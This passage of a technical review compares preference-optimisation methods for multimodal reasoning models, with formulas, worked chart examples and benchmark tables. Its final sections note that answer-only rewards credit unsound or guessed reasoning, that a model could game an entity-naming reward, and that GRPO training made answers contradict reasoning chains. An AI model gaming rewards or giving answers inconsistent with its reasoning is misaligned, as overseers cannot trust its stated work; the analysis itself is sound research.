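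In the training curves, DPO's chosen reward rose at first, fell after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while its rejected reward ended at about −25. ACPO's chosen reward ended near +10 and its rejected reward near −20. The curves support the claim that ACPO protects the chosen responses better. But with β = 0.1, a reward of +2 is a log-ratio of +20, so DPO's chosen responses were still hundreds of millions of times as probable as under the reference model. They had lost probability since their peak, but this run doesn't show likelihood displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

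Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models that had gone through SFT but no preference training. The table gives their scores on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. IPO trains toward a fixed difference between the log-ratios, and SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed for text models, multiplies the rejected reward by a number below 1, here 0.95.

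| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models worse and ACPO made both slightly better. But on the 14-billion-parameter model, DPO-Shift came within 0.22 points of ACPO with a much simpler change. The comparison also leaves out DPO with an SFT loss, although the InternVL3 developers had used that combination.

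The gain in reasoning is less clear. When Huang and colleagues fixed α at 1, the 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score fell to DPO's level, but its score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 83.0%. Nobody outside the company can easily repeat the experiments because the roughly 320,000 preference pairs are private.

The evidence that language habits fill the gap is indirect. As responses grew longer, the ACPO model kept more of its attention on the image than the DPO model did, by 4.66% on average. But a model can attend to an image without using it correctly, and Huang and colleagues did not report whether image-dependent words lost more probability than other words.

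A second multimodal method, CW-DPO, addresses the squeezing effect. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026), argue that DPO keeps pushing against rejected responses that the model has already learned to avoid. They multiply the rejected log-ratio by a "cooling weight":

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_0}{\tau}\right)$$

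Here, ℓ̄(*y*_l) is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, ℓ₀ sets the level at which the push weakens, and τ controls how abruptly it weakens. With ℓ₀ = −3 and τ = 1, a rejected response averaging −1 gets a weight of 0.88, and one averaging −5 gets 0.12.

An earlier SFT stage also includes slightly wrong responses. The paper says this stage keeps wrong responses from becoming too improbable, but the formula instead pushes their probability down to a set level and then stops.

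On 1,000 image-captioning examples, standard DPO moved about 45% of the probability away from where it had been, compared with about 15% for CW-DPO. DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, while CW-DPO put 50% to 60% there. This is direct evidence of squeezing in a multimodal model, but it comes from captioning, where many next words are suitable. When the model has to read "40°" from a diagram, it should concentrate probability on one token, provided that token is correct.

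Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 70.2% on MMMU before training, 71.1% after DPO and 74.6% after CW-DPO. With a constant weight instead of the cooling weight, it scored 73.6%, so adapting the weight to each response added about one point. They note that their analysis focuses on captioning and that long multimodal reasoning would need further work.

### What each repair holds fixed

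The table compares two of the repairs using the gradient example. The first row repeats the earlier numbers. In the second, an SFT loss makes the push for the chosen response 50% stronger. In the third, the push against the rejected response is 30% weaker.

| Update | Chosen | Rejected | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| DPO with an SFT loss | +1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
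| DPO with a weaker push on the rejected response | +0.5 | −1.3 | 1.8 |

Both changes help keep the chosen response from becoming less probable, but they leave a smaller gap between it and the rejected response. An SFT loss keeps raising the probability of the chosen response's exact wording, however probable it already is. Adding this loss to plain DPO improved results on reasoning tasks, but correct solutions worded differently may still become less probable.

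An anchor keeps the chosen response's reward above a fixed level. Pal and colleagues add a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less probable than it is under the reference model. Unlike an SFT loss, this penalty disappears once the response's probability is back above that level. MDPO's anchor has a similar purpose.

Giving the rejected response less weight changes the balance between the two responses without holding the likelihood of either fixed. It helps the chosen response only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which Yang and colleagues found was true of 71.4% of test pairs for a Llama 3-8B model. They recommend multiplying the rejected response's term by a factor close to 1, because a smaller factor reduces the margin between the responses more.

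Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence in the original objective, so that both responses stay closer to their reference probabilities. They show that if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, and a response outside it has at least as high a reward, the best solution under KL cuts each response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, removes this fall from the best solution. It divides β by the ratio π_θ/π_ref, so a small fall in the rejected response's probability adds more to the margin than it does in DPO. To reach a margin of 1.5 with β = 0.1 and the chosen response's probability unchanged, the rejected response's log-ratio must fall to −15 under DPO, but only to about −2 under SquaredPO.

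In a test on Reddit summaries with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO still made chosen responses less probable, but much less so than DPO did. After four passes through the data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's only 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the SquaredPO model's. SquaredPO prevented the drop in quality that DPO caused, but barely improved the model. The condition on the divergence is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not proved that it is sufficient.

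### When a fall is harmless

Some fall in the chosen responses may be a normal result of training. Rafailov and colleagues point out in *From r to Q* that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the chosen responses are typical of what that model writes, their average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

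which is negative whenever the model has changed at all. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good solutions 50% each, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The average log-ratio is then −0.51, yet the model still writes a good solution every time. This can't explain every case, however, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models without the initial fine-tuning.

Some evidence also suggests that a small fall in the probability of the chosen responses can help. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained text models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of other models. The trained models did best when they assigned intermediate probabilities to the chosen responses, probably because their answers were more varied. But models that assigned higher probabilities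 did better on factual questions, and reading a number from a diagram is arguably closer to recalling a fact than to writing a varied answer.

Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the fall has gone too far. One is that probability starts to concentrate on a few of the ten most likely next tokens, after spreading more evenly among them. The other is that these ten tokens together lose probability to the rest of the vocabulary. Both signs are easy to monitor, but neither shows whether the tokens that gain probability are correct.

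To test whether a drop in the probability of the recorded chosen solution is harmful, an experimenter could sample many solutions to each problem before and after training and check the reasoning in each against the image. The drop is harmless if the share of sound solutions stays the same or rises.

A less demanding test would track the probabilities of a few prepared solutions, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* did for programs. For the triangle question, these could include the chosen solution, a correct paraphrase, a version that misreads 40° as 46° and one that invents a label at B. A gain in probability would be harmless for the paraphrase but not for the two false versions. Adding a solution that the model wrote without the diagram would also test Huang and colleagues' claim, since that solution should become more likely if language habits are filling the gap.

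## Can pairs be designed to compare the reasoning itself?

Developers can change which responses they pair, how they label them and how strongly the loss pushes on each part. A chart question shows what such changes can do. Suppose a bar chart gives a shop's monthly sales, with the March bar at 50 and the May bar at 80, and the question asks how much more the shop sold in May than in March. A model writes three responses:

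- **A:** "March is 50. May is 80. 80 − 50 = 30."
- **B:** "March is 50. May is 70. 70 − 50 = 20."
- **C:** "March is 60. May is 90. 90 − 60 = 30."

Response B misreads one bar and then subtracts correctly. Response C misreads both bars by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the answer is correct.

### Three ways to label the same chart

Outcome labels allow either A or C to be chosen over B. In the pair A over B, the shared opening cancels, and the responses first differ at the misread bar, which is where the model should learn. DPO also lowers the probability of "70 − 50 = 20", although the subtraction is correct. This probably does little harm, since the model is almost certain of the result once it has written the two numbers. The pair C over B is worse, because it trains the model to prefer "March is 60" to the correct "March is 50".

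A step label limits the comparison to one step. Lai and colleagues introduced this idea for text-only mathematics in 2024, under the name Step-DPO. If *h* is the opening that both candidates share, and *s*_w and *s*_l are the better and worse next steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid v, x, h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid v, x, h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid v, x, h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid v, x, h)}\right)$$

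For the chart, *h* is "March is 50.", the preferred step is "May is 80", and the rejected step is "May is 70". The subtraction lies outside the pair, so training doesn't directly push its probability up or down. But this depends on where a step ends. If the model writes "May is 70, so the difference is 20" as a single step, training again pushes down the probability of the correct subtraction.

Building these pairs also requires finding the wrong step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several ways to do this, including asking a stronger model and searching a tree of partial solutions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Math-Shepherd, a model that counts a step as correct if completions sampled from that point reach the correct answer.

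This method would catch only one of the two misreadings in C. After "March is 60", most completions would read May correctly and arrive at 20, so the first misreading counts as wrong. After "March is 60. May is 90", almost every completion arrives at 30, so the second misreading counts as correct. Comparing two steps that follow the same opening is easier, because the judge only has to decide which is better. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) relies on this kind of comparison in a method for text-only models.

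The third option is a checklist. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, have strong models write one for every question. A judge model then gives each response no credit, half credit or full credit on every item. Essential items contain the core of what the question asks for, while additional items cover relevant facts in the image and intermediate steps. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A plausible checklist for the chart question would score the responses as follows:

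| Item | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is 30 (essential) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| March is 50 (additional) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| May is 80 (additional) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracts March from May (additional) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

A chosen response must get full credit on every essential item, except that one may get half credit. A rejected response must fail an essential item or get only half credit on two. The chosen response must also outscore the rejected one by a minimum margin, which was 5 points in the experiments.

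A leads B by exactly 5 points, so the two form a pair. C can't be chosen over B, because it leads by only one point, and it can't be rejected in favour of A, because it passes the only essential item. The model therefore doesn't learn either to imitate C's misreadings or to avoid them. If the checklist made both readings essential, with a weight of 3 each, A would score 10 and C would score 4, so they would form a valid pair with A as the chosen response.

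### Checklists compared with outcome labels

Yu and colleagues left the DPO loss unchanged and changed only how the pairs are chosen. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct on questions from three benchmarks, pairing the model's own responses either by outcome or by checklist. The table shows accuracy on test questions from the same benchmarks. AI2D contains questions about science diagrams.

| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
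|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| DPO, pairs by outcome | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| DPO, pairs by checklist | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

The fall with outcome labels is surprising, because such labels had greatly raised InternVL2-8B's accuracy on M3CoT. But that model started 20 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The checklist rules also discard responses that repeat themselves or mix languages, and they allow each response in at most two pairs. If the outcome-based pairs weren't screened this way, that could explain part of the difference.

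In a broader test on a private benchmark, three rounds of training on checklist pairs raised the average score from 59.48 to 61.01. Perception improved from 56.26 to 62.82, but reasoning barely changed, from 51.53 to 51.62. The training also made the model's answers more concise. When Yu and colleagues instead instructed the original model to be concise, its reasoning score fell to 42.86, so maintaining the score with shorter answers may count as a gain. When the training did not distinguish between essential and additional checklist items, the average fell to 58.36, below that of the original model.

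The method needs a lot of computation because the model writes 32 responses to each question and the judge scores each response three times, for a total of 96 scorings per question. Developers can reuse the checklists for other models, and Yu and colleagues built a pool of 300,000 questions with checklists for this purpose.

The items only decide which responses form a pair, so the loss doesn't depend on which item the rejected response failed. Training on the pair A over B is the same as it would be with an outcome label. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) loses information in a similar way. It scores every step on qualities such as logical consistency and agreement with the image, but combines the scores and applies DPO to whole chains.

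### Different weights for describing and inferring

In *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) put some of this information into the loss. They work on spatial questions, such as how far apart two objects in a photograph are, and split each response into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows.

For each question, they collect eight responses: two each from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, their own model after SFT, and a tree search that combines several models. GPT-4o is given the correct answer and scores each response's description and reasoning separately. It also checks spatial statements against a depth map, which estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The response with the highest total score becomes the chosen one, and the lowest becomes the rejected one. The dataset has 400,000 pairs,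 which implies about 3.2 million scored responses.

Their loss, fine-grained DPO (fDPO), gives each part its own β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_{\mathrm{desc}} F_{\mathrm{desc}} + \beta_{\mathrm{reas}} F_{\mathrm{reas}}\big), \qquad \beta_s = \beta\,[1 + \alpha(2w_s - 1)], \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\lambda \Delta_s}}{e^{\lambda \Delta_{\mathrm{desc}}} + e^{\lambda \Delta_{\mathrm{reas}}}}$$

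*F*_s is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one for part *s*, and Δ_s is the gap between the two responses' scores for that part. The part with the larger gap gets the larger β. If the description scores differ by 1 point and the reasoning scores by 3, then with the settings that worked best, α = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, the reasoning gets 1.16β and the description 0.84β.

This is a modest change, since neither value can move more than 30% away from β. Both values also stay positive, so if the chosen response has better reasoning but a worse description, fDPO still pushes that description up, though with less weight.

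Even so, the effect on accuracy was large. The table gives results on SpatialRGPT-Bench for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. "Relations" are questions such as which object is taller. "Measurements" are mostly distances and sizes, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 25% of the true value.

| Training | 4B, relations | 4B, measurements | 8B, relations | 8B, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
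| SFT | 69.4 | 30.7 | 79.7 | 37.1 |
| DPO | 79.2 | 56.6 | 91.4 | 68.2 |
| fDPO | 87.3 | 66.8 | 95.5 | 77.3 |

Ordinary DPO produced most of the improvement over SFT, and fDPO added another 4 to 10 points. A test of different values of α supports the idea that the separate weights caused this additional gain. For the smaller model, the plain average over the six kinds of measurement was 57.9 with ordinary DPO (α = 0). It rose to 61.8 with α = 0.1 and 67.8 with α = 0.3, then fell to 66.8 with α = 0.4. However, the researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark used for the main results, which probably overstates the score of the best setting.

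These scores cover only final answers, and the paper's own examples give some reason to doubt the reasoning chains. One chosen response estimates the space between two taxis. Its description assumes that the road is 3 metres wide and each taxi is 1.5 metres wide, and its reasoning concludes that the taxis are 1.5 metres apart. But two such taxis side by side would fill the road, leaving no space between them. The example also shows how hard it is to separate description from reasoning, since the description includes an assumption about the width of a typical road.

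Shen and colleagues also made 100,000 pairs that differ only in the conclusion (for example, 10 metres instead of 11), so these pairs directly train only the conclusion.

### Corrected chains

Fang and colleagues have a stronger model, Qwen3-VL, repair the reasoning chain instead of choosing between finished responses. For 20,000 questions, Qwen3-VL looks for hallucinations in the chain written by the model being fine-tuned and corrects them with as few changes as possible, using the image and a reference answer. The corrected chain followed by the reference answer becomes the chosen response. The method pairs it with three rejected responses from the model being fine-tuned: its original response, one it writes with 30% of the image masked, and one it writes after an instruction to invent plausible details.

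The loss has one DPO term for the chains alone and another for the whole responses, plus an anchor on the chosen chain and response. Since chain tokens appear in both DPO terms, they start with 1.5 to 3 times the weight of answer tokens, depending on each model's setting.

An experiment on Orsta-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, separates the effects of the two terms. The table shows the percentage of image descriptions that mention an absent object and, for a second test, the percentage of sentences that an AI judge found to contain a hallucination. All the trained versions first went through SFT on the model's own chains, with the least informative 10% of tokens removed.

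| Training | Hallucinated descriptions | Hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| SFT only | 39.7 | 29.2 |
| SFT, then chain term and anchor | 39.7 | 29.4 |
| SFT, then whole-response term and anchor | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| SFT, then both terms and anchor | 35.3 | 26.3 |

Without the whole-response term, the preference between chains gave no measurable improvement over SFT. Combined with that term, it lowered the share of hallucinated descriptions by 2.0 points. This reduction is smaller than the test's standard error, although the second test also showed an improvement. The results suggest that comparing chains directly can help, but they don't support dropping the whole-response comparison in its favor.

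Fang and colleagues build the chosen response by attaching the reference answer to a chain that a different model has edited, so the answer may not follow from the chain. In response B, the corrector might change "May is 70" to "May is 80" but leave the subtraction below it unchanged. RC-DPO, the method by Kong and colleagues, addresses the connection between chain and answer more directly by comparing how well two chains support the same answer.

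### Pairs that differ only in the error

Accurate labels are of limited use if the model can tell the responses apart by their style. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) start with a correct response and have GPT-4o change only the key words, for example turning four planes into six. The dataset has 30,000 such pairs. On average, the two responses differ by 6 word edits and 3 tokens in length, compared with 30 to 97 edits and 15 to 27 tokens in four earlier datasets.

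VaPR uses the ordinary DPO loss, so the fairest comparison is with DPO on other data. Models trained on VaPR scored 4% to 6% higher on average than models trained on POVID or SIMA, two earlier datasets. With POVID, the model soon ranked all the pairs correctly, while with VaPR it improved more slowly and never ranked them all correctly. Wadhawan and colleagues take this as a sign that POVID lets the model rely on style and length. It could also mean that the errors in POVID are easier to see.

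VaPR raised average scores on ten benchmarks over the untreated models by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the newer models gained less. On MathVista, VaPR raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 58.6% to 59.8%, while SFT on the same correct responses lowered it from 58.6% to 56.8%. This suggests that the gain came from contrasting the correct responses with the edited versions.

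Almost identical responses bring back the risk of likelihood displacement. VaPR's scores show no obvious damage, but its short answers and captions leave less shared text after the error than a long reasoning chain would. The model may also recognise some edits without the image, for example if "six planes" is a less likely phrase than "four planes". Pairs that keep the response fixed and change the image avoid this second problem.

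In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) keep existing pairs and change how much each one counts. They found that DPO learns easy pairs quickly and makes less progress on difficult ones. They estimate difficulty by measuring how much better the chosen response matches the image than the rejected one, according to CLIP, and how much more probable it is, according to LLaVA. A large gap means the pair is easy. They then multiply β (0.2) by a factor that ranges from 1 for the most difficult pairs to 2 for the easiest.

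The higher β gives easy pairs more influence early in training, but that influence also falls faster as the chosen log-ratio rises above the rejected one. At the start, each token gets a weight of 0.1 in a difficult pair (β = 0.2) and 0.2 in an easy one (β = 0.4). Once the difference between the log-ratios reaches 10, the weight is 0.024 in the difficult pair and 0.007 in the easy one, so the easy pair has almost stopped affecting the model.

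The next table compares both methods on the same kind of preference data. It gives the percentage of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination, where lower is better, and accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice test.

| Model | Measure | Untreated | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hallucinated descriptions | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
| | SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
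| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Hallucinated descriptions | 33.9 | 45.7 | 32.2 |
| | SEED-Bench | 67.5 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Hallucinated descriptions | 70.4 | 59.0 | 51.8 |
| | SEED-Bench | 75.8 | 73.7 | 75.6 |

DA-DPO did better than DPO in every comparison, mainly by avoiding some of the damage that DPO caused. It never raised SEED-Bench accuracy above that of the original model. The DPO results for LLaVA-1.5-7B come from a model that another group released, so the other two models provide a cleaner comparison. DA-DPO requires little extra computation, because CLIP and LLaVA only have to score the existing responses once. Deleting the easiest half of the pairs worked less well than DA-DPO and reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's SEED-Bench accuracy to 52.2%.

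The difficulty estimate is less suitable for reasoning chains. CLIP accepts only a limited amount of text, so Qiu and colleagues cut off the end of long responses. If response B came after a long introduction, CLIP might never process the misread bar.

### When the judge is wrong

Difficult pairs are also more likely to have wrong labels. Qiu and colleagues trained separate models on pairs of different difficulty, as estimated by LLaVA, and found that training on the most difficult quarter reduced hallucination less than training on the next most difficult quarter. They suggest that some of the "rejected" responses in the most difficult quarter were in fact correct.

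Checklists make judges somewhat more accurate. On five sets of labelled preferences, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B agreed with the labels 71.7% of the time without a checklist and 74.8% with one, about the same as GPT-5.4 without one (74.9%). But on one of the five sets, the checklist lowered agreement from 70.7% to 69.1%. Even with a checklist, the judge disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, though some labels record people's general preferences rather than clear errors. Correcting a chain is harder than comparing two responses, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3-VL failed to repair some of their chains properly.

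VaPR largely avoids this problem because it starts with a correct response and inserts the error. Human checkers found that 97% of 500 edited responses met the requirements. But the inserted errors may not be ones a model would make. If the May bar ends between two gridlines, a model might well read it as 70. GPT-4o edits the text without seeing the chart, so it could just as easily change 80 to 20, an error the model already avoids.

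### Comparing where the model looks

Most of these studies don't test whether the chains became sounder. Shen and colleagues show a few selected chains, while Yu, Wadhawan, Qiu and their colleagues report benchmark scores. Fang and colleagues measured hallucination separately in chains and answers, but only in models they had not yet trained.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues evaluated an intermediate step directly in *Unsupervised Visual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Preference Optimization* (ICCV 2025). In their method, UV-CoT, a model first writes the coordinates of the image region it needs to inspect, then answers the question using both the full image and the cropped region. For the chart question, a good region would contain the two bars and the scale.

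To create preference pairs, the model proposes several regions and answers the question with each of them. A second model, OmniLMM-12B, scores both the regions and the resulting answers, and the region with the higher combined score becomes the preferred one. When OmniLMM-12B scored only the regions, the trained model's average result on six datasets, with GPT-4o grading each answer from 0 to 1, fell from 0.494 to 0.406. That was lower than the 0.417 it achieved without inspecting any region. But even when the answers are scored, a region around the wrong bar can still score well if the model happens to guess correctly.

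The loss requires a larger margin when the scores are further apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sDPO}} = -\log \sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = g(s_w) - g(s_l)$$

In this formula, *m* is the ordinary DPO margin, *s*_w and *s*_l are the scores of the two regions, and *g* is an increasing function. If Δ is 1, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so the model keeps learning from a pair that ordinary DPO would treat as mostly solved. The average was 0.494 with the new loss and 0.475 with the ordinary DPO loss. Creating new pairs from the updated model in four rounds made a bigger difference, since a single round reached only 0.459. These results also include SFT on a small set of regions marked by people. UV-CoT used 249,000 preference pairs and took about 140 hours on eight A100 GPUs, with more than half of that time spent making the pairs.

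GPT-4o also graded the regions themselves. On five of the six datasets, UV-CoT's regions scored higher than those of Visual-CoT-7B, a model trained by SFT on regions marked by people. The preference training seems to have improved the intermediate step as well as the answers, although the evidence again depends on an AI judge.

On documents and infographics, the regions still received grades below 0.21. When Zhao and colleagues gave the model regions people had marked, its score rose from 0.283 to 0.528 on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, and from 0.198 to 0.504 on InfographicsVQA. On Flickr30k, a set of photographs, it rose only from 0.649 to 0.655. For images full of text and numbers, much of the remaining error came from the model looking at the wrong regions.

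## Does online reinforcement learning avoid these limits?

UV-CoT did better when Zhao, Zhu and colleagues made new preference pairs from the updated model in each of four rounds. Online reinforcement learning takes this idea further by having the model write new responses throughout training. A program scores each batch, and the updated model writes the next one. If the score depends on a final answer that a program can check, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

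Online reinforcement learning trains on new responses from the model, which solves some of the problems with fixed preference pairs. But the score usually still depends only on the final answer, so unsound reasoning that reaches the correct answer scores as high as sound reasoning.

### Comparing a group of responses

A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, often eight, and each response *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

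$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

This number is the response's *advantage*. Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose two of eight solutions to the triangle question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If six of the eight are correct, the values become +0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore gives more weight to each rare outcome, whether it is a correct solution to a hard question or a wrong solution to an easy one.

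The model may go through several updates on one batch, and by the later ones it has moved away from the version that wrote the responses. GRPO limits how far each batch can push it. If ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, the token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that has risen from 50% to 60% has reached the limit and gets no further push from that batch. Many versions also include a KL penalty that keeps the model near a reference model.

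*InternVL3.5* uses a variant called GSPO, without the KL penalty. GSPO replaces the separate ratios with one ratio for the whole response, averaged over its tokens:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid v, x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If a 200-token response has a total log-ratio of +2, averaging it over the tokens gives a ratio of 1.01, whether every token became 1% more probable or a single token rose from 10% to 74%. GRPO would clip that single token, because its ratio is 7.4. Averaging also removes a problem with DPO, whose implicit reward is a sum that tends to grow with response length.

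### Which limits disappear

Stale responses are much less of a problem with online reinforcement learning. GRPO trains on the model's current mistakes, whereas a fixed preference pair may contain a mistake the model no longer makes. GRPO also compares a whole group of responses instead of two, so how strongly it reinforces or discourages each response depends on how often the model succeeds.

GRPO also doesn't have to infer rewards from choices. It gives a correct answer a reward of 1, so labels that never vary no longer imply an infinite difference in reward.

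Likelihood displacement is harder to assess. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong responses, and because all responses share the same parameters, this could make correct ones less likely too. But if correct responses become rarer, each one that is still sampled gets a larger advantage, such as +2.65 when only one of eight is correct. This correction stops when no response in the group is correct.

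Online reinforcement learning does not change the information in the reward. If one of the two triangle solutions that reach the correct answer contains the invented 70° label, every token in it, including the false statement, gets the same +1.73 as the tokens in the sound solution. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also earn the full reward.

Online training has another weakness, since every advantage is zero when all the responses in a group are correct or all are wrong. In *Skywork R1V2*, the share of training samples with a nonzero advantage fell from about 60% at the start to under 40% later. Storing useful samples in a buffer and reusing them kept the share above 60% and made training more efficient, but it hardly changed the final scores, which rose from 73.4% to 73.6% on MMMU and stayed at 74.0% on MathVista.

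### The same model trained both ways

The InternVL3.5 developers trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model with MPO (DPO plus two other losses), with GSPO, or with MPO followed by GSPO, which they call Cascade Reinforcement Learning. The table gives the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks and three of the individual scores.

| Training | GPU hours | Average | MathVision | We-Math | LogicVista |
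|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 53.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| GSPO, one round | 5,500 | 57.3 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 54.8 |
| GSPO, two rounds | 11,000 | 58.2 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

One round of GSPO beat MPO by only 1.0 point and needed about 18 times as many GPU hours. MPO followed by GSPO did better than two rounds of GSPO, with about half the GPU hours. The developers attribute this to MPO giving online training a stronger starting model, which writes better responses and trains more stably. MPO can also reuse the same responses to train several models, which spreads out the compute needed to generate them.

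MPO did better than GSPO alone on MathVision and LogicVista, so online training wasn't better at everything. The developers also report scores after each stage for eight models with one billion to 241 billion parameters. MPO raised their averages by 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO then added another 2.9 to 9.6. On LogicVista, however, five of the eight models' scores fell during the online stage. All these scores count correct final answers, so they don't show which method produced sounder reasoning chains.

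A second comparison includes some evidence about the chains. In *Structured and Abstractive Reasoning on Multi-modal Relational Knowledge Images*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of small knowledge graphs, in which labelled arrows connect people, places and things. The eight tasks include counting the arrows, finding an entity that doesn't belong and filling in a missing one. After SFT, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL models with either DPO or GRPO. For DPO, they paired the model's wrong responses with correct ones generated from the graph.

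They also tested a version of GRPO, called KGRPO, that rewards the model for naming the right entities. If *r*_acc is the reward for a correct answer and *r*_know is the share of the graph's entities that appear in the response, the total is

$$r = \omega\, r_{\mathrm{acc}} + (1-\omega)\, r_{\mathrm{know}}$$

where ω sets the balance. The table gives the average task score and the average mark that a judge model gave the chains on seven of the tasks, by comparing them with reference chains.

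| Training | 3B, tasks | 3B, chains | 7B, tasks | 7B, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.2 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 59.8 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 58.4 | 64.1 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| SFT, then KGRPO | 63.6 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 75.3 |

GRPO led DPO by 1.1 points on the larger model and trailed it by 1.5 on the smaller one. With 6,400 test questions, differences this small could be partly due to chance. DPO's lead on the smaller model came from counting, especially counting relations, where it scored 89.3% and GRPO 71.6%. On the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues classify as reasoning, GRPO was ahead by 1.3 to 4.9 points.

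DPO had one advantage in this comparison, because its chosen responses contained correct chains, while GRPO's reward depended only on the answer. GRPO still improved the chain marks about as much on the smaller model and more on the larger one, so answer-only rewards don't always make chains worse. In these tasks, a model that miscounts or overlooks an entity will often get the answer wrong, so the answer may be a fairly good test of the chain.

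KGRPO did best on both models, which suggests that scoring part of the chain matters more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. But its extra reward requires a complete list of what the picture contains, which the researchers had only because they drew the pictures from known graphs. The reward also checks only whether the entities' names appear, so a model could earn it by listing every entity and then reasoning badly.

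### When chain and answer stop agreeing

On ordinary mathematics and science questions, rewarding only the final answer can make a model's reasoning chain less consistent with that answer. Jia and colleagues, whose model derived −11 but answered 10, tracked this problem during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A judge model extracted each chain's conclusion and compared it with the final answer. Their main measure, reliability-conditioned accuracy, is the percentage of answers that are correct and agree with the chain.

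During training, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. Reliability-conditioned accuracy peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Over the same period, correct answers that contradicted their reasoning chains grew from 2% to 6% of all responses. Inconsistency among all responses, right or wrong, rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

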